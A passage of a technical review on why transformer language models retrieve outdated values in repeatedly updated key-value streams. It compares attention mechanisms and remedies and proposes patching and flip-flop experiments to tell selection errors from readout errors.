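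All the items in these lists were different, so the experiments did not test several values of one key. Still, the results suggest that, of these mechanisms, only the positional one could choose between such values. The lexical mechanism can't choose between four values that all belong with "visual art", and a pointer to "seascape" can only preserve a choice that another part of the network has already made.

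A blurred position signal might be enough in Wang and Sun's streams, because the records close to the target usually have other keys and the lexical mechanism could exclude them.

Filler weakens these mechanisms too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. It remained stronger in the second half, while the lexical mechanism weakened overall.

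Some models also lose track of keys that have only one value each. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of key-value pairs, some distracting text and a question about one pair. They recorded the smallest number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance. This was between 3 and 6 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24. A model that fails with single values may also fail an update test for reasons unrelated to order, so such a test needs a control with one value per key.

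### Whether the two accounts conflict

Cheng and colleagues and Gong both find that attention goes to matching content even when it is in the wrong place. Cheng and colleagues' network has to return a value, so copying the wrong record usually produces the wrong answer. In Gong's N-back task, a model that attends to a lure can still reject it after checking the distance, but Gong's models made little use of the distance information they had.

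The networks also differ greatly in size and depth. A network with only two layers that can attend to the whole prompt has little chance to correct a wrong choice. In a large model, some heads may copy "seascape" while others copy "Braque", and later layers determine which value wins. Each head that copies "Braque" has made a selection error, but the final answer also depends on readout.

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found signs of such a conflict in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which used the wrong operation. Across their tasks, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. In 81% of the cases where the bad example turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model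 had used the bad example's operation.

Both operations were detectable in the early and middle layers, but a preference between them appeared only in late layers. After one bad example, the wrong operation's probability near the output rose from 0 to 0.22, while the correct operation's probability fell from 0.53 to 0.39. Jiao and colleagues connect the failure to two groups of attention heads. One group, in earlier layers, attends too strongly to certain positions, and the other, in late layers, shifts towards supporting the wrong operation. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The task involved inferring a rule rather than looking up a value, but the result makes it plausible that selection and readout can both contribute to the same wrong answer.

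For superseded values, selection errors seem the more likely starting point. The old values match the question as well as the target does, and both sets of experiments show attention following a match to the wrong place. Chattaraj and Raj proposed explanations of both kinds, but their evidence is the models' answers, which can't show where attention went.

A direct test would measure attention and then change it during wrong answers on the update task itself. It would need a model with accessible activations, single-token values, one queried key and neutral filler to keep prompt length constant. The test could have four steps:

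1. Run pairs of prompts that differ only in the latest value, and use activation patching to find the heads that carry this value to the answer.
2. On wrong answers, compare the attention these heads give to the latest value with the attention they give to the value the model returned.
3. Replace the old values' key vectors with key vectors from records of other keys, and leave all value vectors unchanged.
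4. In a separate run, fix the attention weights as they were during the error, and replace the old values' value vectors with an average that favours no particular answer.

If most errors are selection errors, the heads will attend mostly to the returned value in step 2, and step 3 will restore the correct answer. If most are readout errors, the heads will already attend mostly to the latest value, and step 4 will restore the correct answer. Researchers would have to make these changes in several layers, because tokens after an old value can carry copies of it. Repeating the test at 4, 40 and 400 updates would show whether the same kind of error is the most common throughout the interference curve.

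## What reduces interference and what that shows about its cause

A remedy for interference is also a test of its cause, because different explanations imply different changes in the curve of accuracy against update count. Deleting the superseded values should make accuracy independent of the update count. If superseded values interfere by drawing attention away from the target, lowering all their scores by a fixed amount should shift the curve so that the model tolerates several times as many updates as before. A penalty that grows with every later update should make accuracy level off above zero. Sharper attention alone should not reduce interference from superseded values that score exactly as high as the target.

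### Instructions to forget

Wang and Sun inserted instructions near the end of streams with 46 keys, after most of the superseded values and before most of the latest ones. One was to forget all previous updates to a named key, another was to pay close attention to the updates that followed, and the third was a notice that a new session was beginning. The forget instruction raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. The other two also had little effect on most models. Accuracy should have risen sharply if models could use such an instruction to lower the attention scores of earlier records.

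The forget instruction changed which wrong values the models returned. In a test with 20 updates per key, Wang and Sun gave the instruction for only some keys. Errors for those keys clustered at the values just before the instruction, while errors for the other keys did not.

One possible reason is that the instruction repeats the name of the key. A query about visual art would then match the words "visual art" in the instruction, and an attention head that reads from nearby text would retrieve a value the model should ignore. A control sentence that mentions visual art without asking the model to forget anything would test this.

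A simulated exchange worked much better. With 120 updates left, Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current value of every key and a made-up assistant reply, then put the remaining updates in a new user message. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it did at 30 to 45 without it.

The reset therefore had about the same effect as deleting 70% to 80% of the values. In the softmax formula with equal competitors, this corresponds to raising the target's margin by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The old records evidently still competed after the reset, but less strongly. A complete reset would have raised accuracy far more. If the 120 updates are records of all keys together, each key has fewer than three values after the reset on average, and these include about 93% of the latest values. Accuracy also kept falling as the update count grew, although the text after the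 reset did not get longer.

Announcing a new session described a similar boundary in words but barely helped. The simulated exchange may have worked better because chat models learn from conversations in which a new user message often starts a new task. But the exchange also repeated the request and supplied a false answer for every key, so the message boundary may not be the only cause. The false answers should have made the task harder, because they added competing values for the same keys.

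### Reasoning and running code

Wang and Sun also asked models to work out which part of the text mattered before answering. The models correctly stated that the answers were at the very end, but their accuracy did not improve. The errors are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task. Difficulty with the lookup would better explain the result, because knowing that the answer is near the end does not identify the right record among the dozens there.

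Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, gave no consistent benefit in the four pairs of base and reasoning models that Wang and Sun compared. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than its base model, DeepSeek-V3, beyond 12 updates. Only Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra improved on its base model, which was the weakest of the four.

Reasoning should help if the model uses it to replace the difficult lookup with an easier one. A model could keep a running list of current values as it goes through the whole stream, but at 100 updates per key the stream alone has roughly 28,000 to 37,000 tokens. Wang and Sun's reasoning models ran out of output at about that point or earlier. A shorter method would be to copy out the last 200 records, which takes about 1,400 tokens and covers nearly all the latest values. Each copied word helps the model find the next, so copying does not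 require a separate choice among old values for every key. The model could then pick the latest values from a much shorter list. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model does this, so it would be useful to examine what it writes while it reasons.

Results from newer reasoning models are inconclusive, since GPT-5 was perfect in Guo and colleagues' test with a single variable but far from perfect in Chattaraj and Raj's test with 46 keys.

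A model that can run code could avoid the problem. If the records are in a file, a short program can store each value under its key and overwrite the previous one. A perfect score would then show that the model wrote the right program, but would not measure interference in its attention. If the records exist only in the prompt, the model must first copy them into the program, which brings back the problem of output length.

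### Removing old records before the model reads them

A system that prepares the prompt can delete superseded values itself. The simplest form of deduplication keeps only the last record of each key, which would reduce Wang and Sun's longest stream from 18,400 records to 46. A system that searches a store of documents can apply the same rule to its results before passing them to the model.

Deleting the competing records should reduce interference whether the errors arise in selection or in readout, since the model cannot return a value that is no longer in the prompt. Deletion also shortens the prompt, so a test of the cause would have to replace the deleted records with neutral filler, as Guo and colleagues' controls did.

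Deduplication is harder in ordinary text, which has no fixed keys. A filter has to determine whether "the door code for the north warehouse" and "the new code for the warehouse up north" refer to the same thing. A filter that matches too strictly leaves competing entries in the prompt, while one that matches too loosely may treat the north garage as the north warehouse and delete a code that is still valid.

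Even a filter that identifies every key correctly can delete something the model needs. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's blood pressure has risen since triage, which requires the old reading. In a log of moves, an old record can also determine a current value. Suppose a pump goes into slot 3, the contents of slot 3 then move to slot 7, and a valve goes into slot 3. A filter that keeps only the latest line about each slot deletes the first line, so the model can't tell that slot 7 now holds the pump. Wang and Sun raise a similar objection to their own reset, which weakens the influence of all earlier text, including text that a later question may need.

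### SleepGate

*Learning to Forget* proposes a method called SleepGate, which keeps the old records but lowers their attention scores. It works on the model's cache, the stored key and value vectors of the tokens read so far:

1. Tagging: a small component computes a signature for each entry from its key vector and those of its neighbours. If a later entry has a similar signature, the component marks the earlier one as superseded.
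2. Scoring: a two-layer network uses this mark, the entry's age, its vectors and other information to give the entry a retention score r between 0 and 1.
3. Biasing: the model runs a second time and adds 5 · ln(r) to the entry's attention score. This multiplies the entry's weight, before softmax normalises it, by r to the fifth power.

In an ordinary transformer, the vectors at "Pollock" cannot encode that "Basquiat" came later. The second run avoids this limit because SleepGate marks the entry for "Pollock" after the model has read both.

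The experiment used a four-layer transformer with 793,344 parameters, and SleepGate's components added 15.6% more. Each stream had a single key with up to 30 values. The table compares SleepGate with an ordinary transformer that keeps its full cache, using 200 streams at each length.

| Values of the key | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate: correct | 82.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 73.5% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
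| SleepGate: old value | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 23.5% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| Full cache: correct | 8.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Full cache: old value | 0% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% |

The comparison does not show how much interference SleepGate removes, because the ordinary transformer had evidently not learned the basic lookup. It was right only 8% of the time when the key had a single value and there was nothing to interfere with it.

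SleepGate's training included correct labels for superseded entries, and with up to 10 values it rarely returned an old one. This is consistent with the idea that selecting the latest value is easy once something marks the others as old.

One of the paper's two explanations for the collapse from 15 values onwards is that small remaining weights on many old entries add up. But at a retention score of 0.01, the paper's example, each old entry keeps one ten-billionth of its weight, which is too little for 29 of them to matter. If all entries match the query equally and the target has a score of 1, the 29 old entries would need scores of about 0.5 for their combined weight to equal the target's. The network must therefore have failed to give low scores to many old entries.

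Insufficient training seems at least as likely as the second explanation, that the signatures cannot distinguish 30 records of one key. The streams reached 30 values only towards the end of training, and the tagger only has to detect that the records' signatures are similar and that another record came later.

The paper also derives an accuracy of 1/n from an equal split of attention among n values, and claims that this explains Wang and Sun's log-linear decline. However, 1/n plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, and Wang and Sun's accuracy axis is not logarithmic.

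### Forget gates

Other remedies change the attention formula so that later text reduces the weight of earlier records. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, compute a gate f between 0 and 1 at every token. If F is the product of the gates of all tokens after a record, up to and including the query, then

attention weight = F · exp(score) / sum of F · exp(score) over all positions

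A gate of 1 leaves earlier tokens unchanged, and a small gate weakens all of them. If the gate is the same at every token, the formula is equivalent to ALiBi, the position encoding that lowers scores in proportion to distance. The model can instead learn to vary the gates with the text.

Forget gates could in principle make an interference curve level off, because they can give later records a steady advantage, as ALiBi does. In Wang and Sun's shuffled streams, gates that reduce earlier weights by a factor of 0.937 per record would give each value an average lead of about 3 points over the one before. That would be enough for the latest value to keep about 95% of the weight on its key. However, late records about other keys would gain too, and a head with these gates would be useless for retrieving the first value.

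Lin, He and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens. Within that length, the gated models found a single needle almost every time, which shows that gates do not necessarily prevent retrieval from distant text. The test had only one needle, so it did not measure how the models handle superseded values.

A forget gate also cannot weaken one record without weakening everything before it. In *First Passage Attention*, Yuxuan Liu (2026) gives the example of someone who types "c", "a" and "t", then presses backspace and types "r". A small gate value at the backspace removes "t" but also suppresses "c" and "a". Similarly, when an update stream changes the value of "visual art" to "seascape", a small gate value at that update would weaken the old values of "visual art" and also the current values of other keys that came earlier.

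First Passage Attention gives each record a level and each token a height. A record loses weight only if a later token's height falls below the record's level. The paper tested this in single attention layers, using sequences of identical keys in which later tokens determined which keys remained valid. With 10 keys and four-dimensional key vectors, First Passage Attention succeeded in 11 of 15 training runs, while forget gates and ordinary softmax never did. The difference disappeared with larger vectors, so the failure is not a general limit of transformers.

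Levels also do not fully solve the update problem. If a later token lowers the height enough to remove an old value of the key "visual art", it also removes every earlier record with a higher level, including current values of other keys. Nearly all the mechanisms that Yuxuan Liu compared failed a recall task with repeated assignments, which is consistent with this difficulty. The paper reports perfect retrieval at eight times the training length, but on a passkey test, which measures resistance to filler.

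### Attention to the latest match

*Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with a search backwards from the query. Each token receives a share of the attention left over from later tokens, depending on how well it matches the query.

Suppose a record of visual art takes 95% of the remaining attention and a record of another key takes 0.1%. If 45 records of other keys follow "seascape", it receives 91% of the attention and all the earlier values together receive at most 5%, regardless of how many old values there are. If the head separated the keys less well, so that each of the 45 records took 2%, "seascape" would receive only 38%.

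Tan and colleagues tested this on variables that repeatedly received new values. In two-layer models with one head per layer, softmax attention with a standard position encoding handled up to 128 variables, while stick-breaking attention handled 192, the most they tried. In a smaller softmax model, they found a head that attended to a variable's first value when a later one was correct. This is direct evidence of a selection error on an update task, though it comes from one example.

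The comparison measures resistance to more variables rather than to more updates. All sequences had 768 tokens, so adding variables left less room to update each one. If each initial record and each later update took two tokens, there was room for about 11 updates per variable with 32 variables, but only two with 128 and one with 192. The hardest prompts had the fewest overwritten values per variable.

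Preferring the latest match does not help a model find an earlier one. *PaTH Attention* (2025) reports that models with forget gates or stick-breaking still have difficulty when a key's value changes repeatedly and they must recall the value from N updates ago.

PaTH lets each new token change how later queries match every earlier key vector. It multiplies those vectors by I − βww′, where I is the identity matrix, w is a unit vector that depends on the new token, w′ is its transpose and β is a number between 0 and 2. With β = 1, this removes the part of each earlier key vector that points along w. If "seascape" produced a w that represents "visual art", queries about visual art would no longer match Braque, Pollock or Basquiat, while keys at right angles to w would be unaffected. This comes close to deleting only the old values of one key, if the model learns to use it this way and has enough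 dimensions to keep the keys apart.

The most extreme version is an exact table. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, rounds every entry of the query and key vectors to 1 or −1, and each query reads only from the latest key vector that matches it exactly, so a new record overwrites any earlier one with the same key vector. Overwriting therefore depends on identical key vectors, which cause a tie in softmax. If the surrounding text changes even one entry of the key vector, the old record stays in the table.

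Brösamle's recall test never repeats a key, and the needle test uses repetitive filler, so neither measures how well this form of attention works for updates. Language models that use it also retrieved single needles less reliably than softmax models. At the larger sizes, they predicted text about as well as softmax models with slightly more than half as many parameters.

### Sharper attention and subtraction

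Another approach, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies every attention score by s · ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a learned number. This makes a token's weight proportional to n raised to the power s · score. It counteracts the spread of attention over long prompts, but it cannot separate equal scores.

Sharpening does help if the scores already slightly favour later values. If each value of a key scores 0.1 points more than the previous one, the latest can have as little as 9.5% of the weight on that key. In a prompt of 8,000 tokens with s = 1, the rule widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and the latest value has at least 59% of the weight. If the scores favour early values, sharpening makes the error worse.

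*Differential Transformer* (2024) computes two sets of attention weights in each head and subtracts one from the other:

output = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)) · V

Q₁, Q₂, K₁ and K₂ hold two sets of query and key vectors, d is their dimension, V holds the value vectors and λ sets how much to subtract. The subtraction cancels attention weight that both sets place on irrelevant text, much as a differential amplifier removes noise common to two signals.

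Four tied values stay tied after subtraction if both sets weight them equally, but not if the first set slightly favours late values and the second slightly favours early ones. In this made-up example, λ is 0.8.

| | Braque | Pollock | Basquiat | seascape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Second set | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| After subtraction | −0.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 10.4% |

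The remaining weights add up to 20%, and "seascape" has 52% of that, compared with 28% before. Subtraction can therefore amplify a weak preference for recent values, but only if one of the two sets already contains it. Subtraction can also make a weight negative, which can cancel a competitor's content in the mixture and could reduce readout errors.

### What each remedy acts on

The table compares the remedies for the case where the old values and the target match the query equally well. The last column gives predictions, not measurements.

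| Remedy | Acts on | Effect on tied old values | Expected interference curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget instruction | Order information, in words | None, unless the model lowers their scores | Little change |
| Simulated exchange | Order information, through a message boundary | Lowers the scores of values before the boundary | Shifts to the right |
| Deduplication | Records present | Deletes them | Flat |
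| SleepGate | Score margin | Lowers the scores of marked values | Flat while the marks are correct |
| Forget gate | Score margin, through order | Weakens them with each update | Levels off |
| Stick-breaking | Order information | Leaves them a small share | Levels off |
| Length-dependent sharpening | Score margin | None | Little change |
| Subtraction | Attention weights, and so readout | None, unless the two sets differ | Depends on the two sets |

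Wang and Sun's results match the first two rows. Together with SleepGate's results for up to 10 values, they suggest that models often lack a usable signal of which record is current. This evidence supports selection errors more strongly than readout errors, but it does not rule out readout errors, because every remedy that takes attention away from old values also removes their content from the output. Gong's removal of competing letters' content has the same problem.

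## Producing retrieval failures on demand in order to study them

Researchers have to examine many individual wrong answers to tell selection errors from readout errors, and a model that retrieves well produces few of them. Collecting 100 failures takes about 20,000 prompts if the model gets 0.5% of lookups wrong, but only about 334 if distractors raise the error rate to 30%.

The number of prompts required is the number of failures needed divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the prompts required. When errors are very rare, a test of ordinary size may find none. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 14% chance of making no mistakes on 2,000 prompts. A perfect score on 2,000 prompts is compatible with any error rate up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

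Very high error rates are not useful either. If a prompt has so many distractors that the model is guessing, we can learn little from its wrong answers about how a normal lookup fails. At a 30% error rate, the same 334 prompts also produce about 234 correct answers to compare with the errors.

### Collecting failures step by step

1. Choose a question with exactly one correct answer. For updates, the prompt has to state that later records replace earlier ones. Values of one token each are easiest to score and to patch.
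2. Run each question without distractors, using neutral filler to bring the prompt to its full length. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with several different fillers.
3. Replace filler with distractors of one kind in graded doses, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Keep the prompt's length and the target's position fixed, as Yinuo Liu did, and save the random seeds so that others can rebuild every prompt.
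4. For each failure, look for a partner prompt that differs in one record and that the model answers correctly.
5. Record which value the model returned, which key it belongs to and where it stands in the prompt.
6. Patch activations between the two prompts.

Building a partner by replacing the record whose value the model returned does not always restore the correct answer, because the model may switch to another old value. If one competitor receives as much attention as the target, replacing it raises the target's share of attention from 50% to nearly 100%. If 20 competitors each receive as much attention as the target, replacing one raises the target's share only from 4.8% to 5%.

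Matched pairs over-represent failures caused by a single record. Researchers should report how many failures could not be paired with a successful retrieval, since a large share would suggest that many weak competitors combined to cause them.

### One pair worked through

Suppose a prompt lists colour codes for several sites and states that the latest record for a site is the valid one. It contains "depot: green" and later "depot: blue", with filler around them, and ends with "The current colour of the depot is". The model answers "green" instead of "blue".

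In the partner prompt, the earlier record is "harbour: green", and the model outputs "blue". If "depot" and "harbour" have the same number of tokens, the two prompts have the same length, the same colours in the same places and the same correct answer.

The logit of "blue" minus the logit of "green" measures how much more likely the model is to output the correct answer, "blue", than "green". The numbers in this table are invented.

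| Run | "Blue" minus "green" | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Partner prompt | +2.0 | |
| Failing prompt | −1.0 | |
| Failing prompt, partner's key vectors at "green" | +1.4 | 80% |
| Failing prompt, partner's value vectors at "green" | −0.8 | 7% |

The last column is the change the patch causes, divided by 3.0, the difference between the two prompts. The key vectors at "green" contain information about the site, so the partner's versions no longer match a question about the depot. A recovery of 80% would therefore point to a selection error. Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of swap to remove failures in their small network. Putting the failing prompt's key vectors into the partner run would test whether they are also enough to cause the error.

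The low figure for value vectors means little, because both prompts have "green" at that position. A better test uses a third prompt with "depot: red" in the same place. If inserting the third prompt's value vectors into the failing run changes the answer from "green" to "red", the model is reading from the old record.

A patch can also disturb the network simply because the inserted vector is larger than the original. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues rescaled each inserted update to the root-mean-square size of the one it replaced. The strongest effects appeared in the same layers and heads without rescaling, so differences in size did not explain their location.

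### Wrong answers to exclude

Some apparent failures come from the test itself or from a refusal to answer:

- Ambiguous questions: a short program that applies the prompt's rules, including its order rule, should find exactly one answer.
- Truncated prompts: software may cut off text that exceeds the context window. The tester should count tokens beforehand and, in separate runs, ask for a unique record at each end of the prompt.
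- Output-format errors: the scoring program may miss a correct answer, or the model may run out of output tokens. The program should search the answer for every value in the prompt, and the tester should read a sample of the answers in which it finds none.
- Refusals: these need their own category, separate from wrong values.

Scoring errors matter most when real failures are rare. If 0.2% of all prompts produce a scoring error, those errors make up 40% of the apparent failures when the measured failure rate is 0.5%, but less than 1% when it is 30%. Natural and induced failures could then look very different even if the genuine failures in both groups were identical.

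Some researchers use a language model to sort failures. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses one to sort them into incoherent answers, failed retrieval, and other problems, including correct answers in the wrong format and truncated output. For simple records, a program can do better by searching the prompt for the returned value, which also identifies the competing record.

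### Flip-flop language modelling

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach to find rare errors in transformers they trained from scratch. Their strings contain the instructions write (w), read (r) and ignore (i), each followed by a 0 or a 1. The bit after a read must equal the bit after the latest write. For example, "w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r" must continue with 1. The overwritten 0 is a superseded value, and the ignored bits are format-only distractors.

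Each string had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Models that had finished learning the task made no errors on new strings with the same mix of instructions as in training. The researchers then changed the mix but kept the rules:

| Test set | Write | Read | Ignore | Strings | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
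| Dense | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

Transformers made errors on both the sparse and the dense strings. The number of errors varied widely between training runs, even when only the random seed differed.

The training mix rarely produces such strings. For a read late in a string, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions is a write is about 1 in 38,000 in the training mix and 37% in the sparse set. This hard case is about 14,000 times more common in the sparse set. The dense set instead adds competing writes, with about 115 per string compared with 26 in the training mix.

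The design has a drawback for studying interference because it uses only two values, so a wrong bit cannot be traced to a particular record. Liu and colleagues also found errors with larger sets of values, which would make such tracing possible.

The task is not hard in itself, since an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that updates a running memory at each step, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Transformers did much better when their training included sparse and dense strings, with no detected errors in 6 of 25 runs. Across 10,625 trained transformers, no other change reliably removed the errors.

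Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task for strings of a fixed length T. In the second layer, position j gets the attention score

score = c · (W + j/T)

W is 1 at a write and at its bit, and 0 elsewhere, and c is a constant. Every write scores higher than every other instruction, and later writes score higher than earlier ones. But scores at neighbouring positions differ by only c/T, so a lead of 6 points per position in a string of 512 symbols requires c to be about 3,100.

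A trained network can get this balance wrong in two ways. Suppose a head gives each write instruction a bonus of 50 points and scores every instruction half a point higher than the one before it. In the training mix, successive writes are 10 instructions apart on average, so the latest write outscores the previous one by about 5 points. In the dense set they are 2.2 apart, and the lead shrinks to 1.1 points, which may be too small. The same head also fails on sparse strings, because after 100 ignored instructions the newest symbols score as high as the write. A steeper position bonus would help on dense strings but hurt on sparse ones.

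The measured errors show a similar conflict, with longer training, or training on more strings from the original mix, reducing errors on sparse strings but increasing them on dense ones. Encouraging sharper attention cut errors by about a factor of ten. In one remaining error, the sharpened attention concentrated strongly on the first write when a later one was correct.

### What later work added

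Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, tested several types of attention on the same kinds of string. The table gives the share of strings answered correctly, averaged over four training runs. All these models scored 100% on the training mix.

| Attention design | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Rotary position encoding | 100% | 72.8% |
| Differential Transformer | 100% | 77.8% |
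| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 93.4% |
| Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

The columns are not directly comparable because one wrong read makes the whole string wrong, and a dense string has about 115 reads while a sparse one has 3.5. If errors are independent, getting 0.15% of dense strings right corresponds to getting about 94% of individual reads right, and getting 72.8% of sparse strings right corresponds to about 91%.

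The models without position encoding and those with rotary encoding fail on opposite test sets, which is good evidence that sparse and dense strings expose different weaknesses.

TRA removes every record whose match with the query falls below a threshold, then applies a recency preference to those that remain. The latest match counts as one step away and the match before it as two, however much other text lies between them. This keeps a strong recency preference from also favouring late records about other keys.

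Models using ALiBi, which consistently favors recent text, also solved both test sets almost perfectly in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). In the same study, models with rotary encoding did poorly on strings eight times as long as their training strings.

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a recency preference helps. With fixed numerical precision, softmax attention has the same expressive power as attention that always picks the leftmost of several equal matches, so it cannot locate the latest write. The two-layer construction is consistent with this because it covers one fixed length and uses larger weights for longer strings.

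Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, fell short of the LSTM's perfect score. On strings unlike its training data, it scored 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two, according to *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026).

### Whether induced and natural failures share a cause

The main objection to this method is that distractors may cause failures largely unrelated to the rare ones in ordinary use. The flip-flop results make this a serious concern, because two ways of inducing errors on the same task exposed different weaknesses.

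Natural errors may also occur without a strong competitor. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that errors on long, repetitive tasks arise when many small errors in attention add up and cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on various tasks, with some deviations. If natural retrieval failures arise this way, replacing one competing record should rarely correct them.

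Four checks would help to establish whether the causes match.

#### Error types at low doses

If natural failures and failures with one or two distractors have the same cause, they should produce a similar mix of wrong answers. With 100 failures in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in the share of one error type. Researchers still need 20,000 prompts to collect the natural group, but they only have to collect it once.

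Researchers have only partly done this check. Wang and Sun found that the positions of wrong values change as updates accumulate, so failures at 400 updates are poor substitutes for failures at four.

In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Almost all their mistakes came at ambiguous transitions, where the text already copied does not determine which word comes next. The paragraphs already contained these competing matches, so no one had to insert distractors. However, the researchers chose text without the meaningful cues that ordinary documents would provide.

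A study of a different kind of failure shows how a fuller check could work. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied failures that fine-tuning had made rare, such as writing insecure code. They made these failures common by reversing the fine-tuning's effect on the model's token probabilities, then extrapolated back to the original rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

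They also estimated how often failures occur without amplification by reweighting the amplified ones. The estimates were good for short expressions, which fail in only one way, but sometimes far off for whole functions, which fail in several ways that amplification does not always reproduce. Distractors could have the same limitation, making one kind of retrieval failure common while leaving others as rare as before.

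A retrieval study could use error rates at high doses to predict the error rate at low doses, then check the prediction by counting errors at low doses. None of the retrieval studies discussed here has done this.

#### The same attention heads

Activation patching can identify the attention heads that carry the wrong value in each group of failures. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random sets of 20 share 0.4 heads on average, so an overlap of ten would not be due to chance. But the shared heads could be ones that take part in every lookup, so the comparison should leave out heads that matter equally in correct answers.

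None of the studies discussed here compares natural and induced retrieval failures in this way, but *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) shows that natural errors can be traced to model components. It examines mistakes with balanced parentheses in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Some attention heads and neurons reliably promoted the correct token, others promoted wrong ones, and errors occurred when the faulty components outweighed the reliable ones. This interference is between components and need not involve competing records in the prompt.

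#### Whether a repair transfers

A repair developed on induced failures should also correct natural ones if both have the same cause. Testing the repair on 100 stored natural failures takes little compute, but in some of them the right and wrong answers may be so close in probability that almost any change to the network corrects the error. The test therefore needs a random change of the same size as a control.

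The test also has to include prompts the model originally answered correctly. If the model failed on 0.5% of prompts before the repair, a repair that fixes every failure but breaks one in 200 correct answers leaves the error rate almost unchanged.

None of the studies discussed here has tested whether a repair for induced retrieval failures also fixes natural ones. Rai and colleagues developed a method that strengthens the reliable components, and researchers could apply the same idea to heads found through distractors. Opper and colleagues report that TRA, which solves both flip-flop test sets, also predicts ordinary text well at up to 32 times the length it was trained on. This is encouraging, but average prediction quality does not show whether natural retrieval errors became rarer.

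#### A change of format

If failures disappear when "depot: green" becomes a sentence or a table row, the repeated format may be causing them. Liu and colleagues rewrote the flip-flop task as a story in which Alice turns a light on or off and Bob eats fruit. Older language models with up to 20 billion parameters still made errors, and more of them in longer stories. The difficulty therefore extends beyond strings of symbols, although the errors in stories may have a different internal cause.

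Results for superseded values depend on the model. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B returned old values both for a single, repeatedly updated variable and in realistic ledgers, but GPT-4o did so only for the single variable. Testing whether the ledger format prevented GPT-4o's errors would require ledgers with as many updates as the single variable had.
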